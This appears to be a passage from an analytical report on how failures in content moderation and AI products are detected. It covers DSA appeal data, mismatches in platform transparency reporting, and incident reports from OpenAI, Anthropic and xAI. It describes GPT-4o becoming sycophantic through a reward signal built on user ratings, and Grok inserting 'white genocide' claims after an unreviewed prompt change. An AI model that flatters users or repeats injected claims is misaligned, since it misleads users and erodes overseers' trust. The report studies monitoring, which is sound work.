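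By September, YouTube was bringing human reviewers back. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes a Financial Times report that the machines had been "overzealous censors". An operator who looked only at the speed or number of removals would have had no reason to reverse the policy.

### Disputes before an independent body

The DSA's out-of-court bodies offer a check on how platforms judge appeals against their own decisions. *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) covers one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, which takes cases from six platforms. The centre's staff decide whether a platform followed its own policies, so their decisions are roughly comparable with the platforms' own reversals.

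The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope and complete enough to process. It made 10,285 decisions by the end of March 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time.

| What the user contested | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
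| Removal of the user's content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content that the platform left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the other 7,378 cases, 72 per cent of all decisions, the platform didn't supply the content. The centre then decided for the user by default, without judging whether the platform had been right. Counting these cases as reversals would give a reversal rate of 88 per cent. If the platforms were right in all of them, the true rate would be 17 per cent. The data can't narrow this range, because the cases that the centre reviewed may differ from those it couldn't review.

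This makes some headlines misleading. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* repeated the centre's statement that more than three quarters of its earlier decisions had overturned the platforms' decisions. The centre said this figure included default decisions, but a reader who remembers only the number would greatly overestimate what the centre had established.

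The largest gap is in cases about suspended accounts, where Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases from Facebook and Instagram. The centre says that platforms sometimes report being unable to find the content, even though the user has provided the details the platforms agreed were necessary. In other cases, they send only the user's profile text, or argue that suspensions for repeatedly sharing possibly violating content fall outside the relevant article of the DSA, which the centre disputes. Platforms, regulators, the Commission and the dispute bodies are working on common standards.

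The centre has more evidence about posts that platforms left up, because it can open the user's link if the platform sends nothing. But campaign groups chose many of these cases. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68 per cent of them. The centre decided against the platforms in about 58 per cent of the other disputes. That is still high, but people rarely go to an outside body over a plainly harmless post, so even this figure is weak evidence about the millions of posts that nobody disputes.

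Winning a dispute doesn't always get a post restored or removed. The centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on those three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. An operator that tracks reversals should therefore log the centre's decision and the platform's action on the post separately.

### Reports that disagree with the public database

Calculating any of these rates requires the number of decisions the platform made. Large platforms report each decision separately in the database and give totals in their half-yearly reports. The European Commission expected that using the same categories in both would let outsiders check one against the other (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

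Trujillo and colleagues ran that check for eight platforms, using 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own terms. Most moderation is of this kind. The table leaves out adverts on YouTube, because YouTube's two counts for those nearly agree.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
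|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

For actions that followed a user's report of illegal content, some platforms instead have more actions in the database than in their own reports. Snapchat has about 1.76 million such actions in the database and 2,961 in its own report.

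The two sources also differ on how much moderation is automated. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, even though it typically acted on the same day the user posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. Using the database to compare reversals of automated and human decisions would give meaningless results for these platforms.

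LinkedIn and Pinterest say they record content as a breach of their terms even if it also breaks the law, and X says it doesn't act on its own initiative against content for being illegal. These statements help explain why hardly any platform reports removing illegal content unprompted, but not why the totals differ. Snapchat gave its accuracy by country instead of by language because it generally doesn't track the language of posts, or can't for some types of content. TikTok and YouTube also used countries, and Pinterest gave no breakdown, perhaps because its content is mostly visual.

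In another anomaly, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google blamed unclear guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices. This explanation is less convincing because the figures covered signed-in users.

Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data which source is right. Separate teams may have prepared the two sets of figures, or the platforms may define an "action" differently in each. The study covers only the first round of reports in the new format. Most of the platforms published a second round in August 2026 and may have fixed some of the problems.

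An error rate calculated from reversals depends on which total is used as the denominator. TikTok has three totals for the same six months: 112 million removals, 169 million database records and 259 million reported actions. These can differ because a platform can also act by hiding a post or suspending an account. If TikTok had reversed 5 million decisions, the rate would be 4.5, 3.0 or 1.9 per cent, depending on the total used, so TikTok could miss a 3 per cent target, just meet it or beat it comfortably.

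Even if the two sources agreed perfectly, they could both be wrong. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a second check, in which regulators or approved researchers obtain the moderated posts, reconstruct what the database should contain and compare that with what it does contain. The DSA already provides a way to request such data. With the same access, researchers could also test a platform's stated precision by judging a random sample of removed posts against the platform's rules. The public database can't be used for that test because it doesn't include the posts.

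## Incident reports: what changed and who noticed

Incident reports sometimes show how a particular fault began or who found it, which appeal figures don't, even though they cover millions of decisions. Some AI companies publish these reports after users have already noticed a failure. They give the causes and dates but usually little of the underlying data.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

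A new reward signal was probably part of the cause. Late in training, software scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

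Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and behaviour with other users'. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Experienced staff also tried it by hand, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

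The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to score well on the same kind of ratings. If OpenAI had counted a thumbs-down as an override, the override rate might even have fallen.

After the launch, OpenAI staff monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days. By Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the release began, and the full one after about five. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that many users had complained that the model praised almost any idea, including destructive ones. OpenAI doesn't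 say whether it first noticed the problem through its own figures or these complaints.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let some volunteers try new versions early. It also said it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. This last change is probably the most useful, because a test for sycophancy won't find the next unexpected fault. But testers may find something odd about most new versions. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how many false alarms the new rule will cause.

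### Faults that reached only some Claude users

In August 2025, three faults lowered the quality of some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the faults to the software and servers that run the models; the models themselves hadn't changed.

| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
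| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens likely, such as Thai words in an English answer | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| New code sometimes discarded the most likely token | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

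The fault that discarded tokens came from an earlier repair. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software occasionally lost the most likely token, and had added a workaround. The following August, engineers thought they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. That fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

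Anthropic had benchmarks, safety tests, performance measures and spot checks, and it tried changes on small groups before a full release. These checks didn't show the decline that users reported. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a test after producing a bad token.

Faults that affect few questions are also hard to see in an average score. Suppose a system normally answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly, and misrouting cuts that to 30 per cent for the questions it affects. If it affects 0.8 per cent of them, the overall score falls by only 0.4 points. By the formula used earlier for audits, the operator would need about 62,000 questions for an 80 per cent chance of noticing the drop. If misrouting affects 16 per cent, the score falls by 8 points and about 170 questions are enough.

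Even 62,000 questions wouldn't reveal the problem if they didn't pass through the faulty routing. Anthropic promised afterwards to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users, which suggests it hadn't done so before.

Users can notice such a fault more easily than someone monitoring averages can, because it may affect a few users repeatedly. Once Anthropic's software had sent someone's request to the wrong server, it usually sent the follow-up requests there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 requests, and 0.8 per cent of all requests go to the wrong server. Those requests could all come from the same eight people. In practice, about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted.

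Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. On 29 August, a routine load balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff didn't immediately connect the jump to the change. Some users had serious problems while others had none, and the three faults produced different symptoms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly if users hadn't submitted them as feedback.

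The blogger Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an Anthropic notice that Opus 4.1 gave lower-quality output for 56.5 hours, until early on 28 August. The dates match the fault that inserted stray characters. If it was the same fault, Anthropic ended it about five days earlier on Opus 4.1 than on Sonnet 4. An operator that finds a fault in one model should immediately check its other models for it.

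Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as closed on 17 September, six weeks after the misrouting began. Besides the continuous tests, Anthropic built evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and it promised better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release, which should work well for that fault because answers to English questions rarely contain Thai and even a few cases would stand out.

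### An unapproved instruction to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the supposed genocide.

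VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. xAI required a review of every prompt change, but whoever made this change bypassed the review. The company mentions automated systems that catch bad answers but does not say whether they raised an alert that day. Users and journalists noticed the problem because Grok's replies are public, and they posted screenshots.

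Grok brought up "white genocide" in its replies for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Many of the replies were deleted. xAI explained the behaviour late on Thursday, after more than a day of questions from reporters.

The company then began publishing Grok's prompts and promised new checks to stop employees from changing them without review. It also said it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that the automated systems miss. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders only if the published version is the one Grok uses.

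Software that compared the running prompt with the last approved version every few minutes would have detected this change almost immediately, without reading any replies. Page hashes reveal unlogged edits in the same way. A person who can bypass review might also be able to switch off the prompt comparison, so a different team should control it. A chart of the topics in Grok's replies would have been a useful second check.

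xAI had already had a warning. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls that in February 2025 the company blamed another unapproved prompt change when Grok briefly censored sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation.

In July 2025, a group of US lawmakers wrote to xAI about antisemitism in Grok's output and asked about the checks the company had promised in May. Their letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), also raises a case of Holocaust denial that xAI had linked to an unauthorised change. The lawmakers associate this case with the update of 14 May, but xAI's first statement about that update doesn't mention Holocaust denial.

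### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem again in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users of Anthropic's coding agent described very different symptoms, depending on when they used it and which features they used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the symptoms to three changes to the product around the models.

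On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking had made the program look frozen for some users. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was much faster but slightly less intelligent, and Anthropic accepted that loss. Users soon complained. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, the company restored the higher default.

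Leaving a default unchanged is much like not overriding a decision. Many users may not have known that the medium effort setting was causing the worse answers, so if Anthropic had looked only at how many users changed it, it could have concluded that most were happy with it.

On 26 March, Anthropic made a change intended to reduce delays when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices and began to repeat itself. The fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' own use of the product. It arose only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed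 it on 10 April.

The same fault probably used up people's usage allowances faster, because Anthropic's servers could no longer reuse stored parts of the conversation. Software can count how often this reuse fails without judging any answers. A separate chart for resumed sessions might have revealed the fault earlier than any test of answer quality.

During the investigation, Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes. The reviewer found the fault when it used the newer Opus 4.7 model and had all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would also have flagged.

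On 16 April, Anthropic told the models to keep their final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between actions. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. Staff already investigating the complaints then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

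In this case, a test found the fault after only four days, but staff ran it because users had complained. Anthropic credits the people who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the repairs possible. By then, Fortune (2026) reports, several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. It also promised to gradually release changes that might make the agent less capable, and said more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public. Its September 2025 reforms had focused on the servers that run the models, but the servers were working properly this time.

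### A word that spread slowly

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much slower change. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

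After the launch of GPT-5.4 in 2026, users and staff noticed another increase. This time OpenAI broke the figures down by the ChatGPT personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. OpenAI found that the reward signal for this personality tended to favour answers with creature words. These words then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, partly because OpenAI trained on some of the model's own answers.

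OpenAI withdrew the personality in March, about four months after it first measured the change, and removed the reward signal and many of the affected training examples. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause. It had the same habit, so they added an instruction against it to the prompt of OpenAI's coding agent.

No failed test or sudden jump in a training measure revealed the overuse of the word "goblin". A chart of the word's frequency would have shown it clearly, but nobody had a reason to draw one. Charting 50,000 words with limits of three standard deviations would produce about 135 false alarms a day. Unneeded mentions of goblins do little harm, but a habit of recommending a particular medicine could spread in the same way.

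### Headlines and news summaries

Google Discover, a feed of articles, began replacing some publishers' headlines with AI-written ones in late 2025. Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect the Steam Machine, a new games machine, to be priced like a console. Google changed the headline to "Steam Machine price revealed", which The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* points out was wrong.

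Hollister (2026), in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, reports that Google defended its AI replacement headlines in January, saying the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". Hollister, a journalist at one of the affected publications, was still finding misleading headlines at every check. Users could be satisfied with such headlines because a reader who sees only the new headline can't tell that it misrepresents the article. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) adds that readers may blame the publisher for the mistake. Google kept the feature for stories on trending topics.

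Journalists also exposed a similar fault in the news notification summaries on Apple's phones. One summary falsely stated that a murder suspect had killed himself. The BBC complained, and Apple switched the summaries off for news apps in January 2025, as The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* describes. In both cases, people who knew the original story were best placed to notice the error. An operator that summarises other people's work could give those people a quick way to report errors and count their reports separately from readers' ratings.

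Tani (2025) reports in *‘Iterate through’* that more than two thirds of the scripts for the Washington Post's AI-made podcasts failed an internal test of whether they met the paper's standards. The Post launched the podcasts anyway in December 2025. Its journalists then complained about errors and invented quotes, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. The Post had a clearer warning than OpenAI, whose testers had only a feeling that something was off.

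### How quickly operators responded

The table covers the failures with reasonably precise dates.

| Failure | How it began | Who or what it affected | Time until repair | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's political replies | Suddenly | Conversations across X | A few hours | Users and journalists |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Suddenly | ChatGPT users generally | 3 days to the first repair, 5 to the full one | Users and staff |
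| Claude Code's length limits | Suddenly | Users of three models | 4 days | Staff investigating complaints |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Suddenly | Sessions resumed after an hour | 15 days | Users |
| Claude's misrouted requests | With a small share that later jumped | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 30 days to the first repair | Users |
| Claude Code's lower default effort | Suddenly | People who kept the default | 34 days | Users |
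| ChatGPT's goblins | Gradually | Mostly the Nerdy personality | About 4 months to the first repair | Users and staff |

Operators repaired sudden, obvious faults within days, while faults that affected fewer people or grew slowly lasted for weeks or months. The lower default effort doesn't fit this pattern. Anthropic knew about it from the start and took 34 days to change its mind, so a faster alert wouldn't have helped.

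A small fault can do as much damage as an obvious one if it lasts long enough. The misrouting affected 0.8 per cent of requests for 24 days before it grew. With steady traffic, that is as many requests as a fault affecting all of them would reach in about four and a half hours.

None of the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI describes an automatic alert that found the fault first. Automatic detection can work. Chauvin and colleagues' outside monitor flagged a model swap that Together AI's change log later confirmed, though this was a recorded change rather than a hidden fault.

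Complaints would be more useful if operators could link them to what had changed. Anthropic received plenty of complaints in August 2025 but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. If software records the model version, server type, prompt version and settings with each complaint, staff can see whether any of these draws far more complaints than the others. In the misrouting case, complaints per thousand requests would probably have been much higher on the wrong servers, even while the overall number looked normal.

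### Failures that nobody reports

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often automatic alerts work. Suppose an operator knows of 50 faults in a year. Its alerts caught 45 before users noticed, and it publishes reports on the five that users found. Anyone who read only those reports would think the alerts had failed every time, although they had caught 90 per cent of the known faults. The true figure could be much lower, because there may be other faults that neither the alerts nor the users caught.

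The same problem affects lists compiled by outsiders. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, tracks publishers' mistakes with AI and asks readers to send in missing cases. In one listed case, The New York Times presented an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quote from him. In another, the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under an invented author's name. Its editors became suspicious only when an invoice arrived under a different name, so the column might never have reached the list if the names had matched.

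Operators may disclose little even about failures they announce. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected services and said the company was investigating, but did not explain what had gone wrong or how the company had found out. To estimate how common such failures are, outsiders would need to know how many faults an operator found, including those it caught before users noticed, and how many changes it made without trouble. None of the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI gives these numbers.
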